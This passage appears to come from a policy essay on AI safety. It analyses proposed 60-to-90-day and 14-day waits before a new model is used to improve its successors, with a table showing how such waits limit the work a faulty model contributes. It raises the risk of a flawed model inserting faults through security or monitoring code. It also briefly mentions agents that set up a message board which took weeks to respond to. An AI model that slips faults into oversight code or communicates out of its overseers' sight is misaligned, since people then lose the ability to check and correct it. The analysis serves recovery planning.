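A company can also make recovery easier by limiting how much it builds on a model whose faults it hasn't had time to find. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would impose such a limit, as part of a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. As quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

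Suppose staff discover a fault in a new model D days after they finish training it. If they let the model contribute to its successors immediately, it may have done so for all D days. If they waited w days first, it contributed for at most D − w days, or not at all if they found the fault before the wait ended.

| When staff discover the fault | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
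|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | 30 days of suspect work | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| After 75 days | 75 | 61 | 15 | 0 |
| After 270 days | 270 | 256 | 210 | 180 |

The wait therefore helps a lot against faults that appear within two or three months, and much less against those that stay hidden longer. In the earlier example of the corrupted filter, a 60-day wait would have kept the sound model A in use until month 6 and cut the suspect period from nine months to seven. The later waits would not have helped, because the model kept in use during each one already had the fault.

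These figures assume that staff find the fault just as quickly during a wait. They might find it more slowly, because many faults appear only when people use a model for real work. The company would have to test the new model intensively in isolation, or the wait would only postpone the discovery. Anthropic's version also restricts only research meant to make future models more capable. If the new model is still allowed to write security or monitoring code during the wait, a fault could enter the stack through that code.

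The main drawback of a waiting period is slower progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI, or AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is fairly short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates use modelling from the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

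Some critics want much more time. Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and Lifland would like a longer wait as part of a wider slowdown. For recovery, however, the promise's small effect on overall progress is an advantage, because companies are more likely to accept a precaution that barely slows them. Fourteen days is still probably too short, since OpenAI took more than seven weeks to go from first noticing its agents' message board in late May to its full response in July.

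The wait would also keep the previous model in daily use for another two or three months. Its software, tools and permissions would still work, so staff could return to it within hours if the new model failed its tests. They could also run a recovery drill during this period, before the new model had changed anything they might need to restore.
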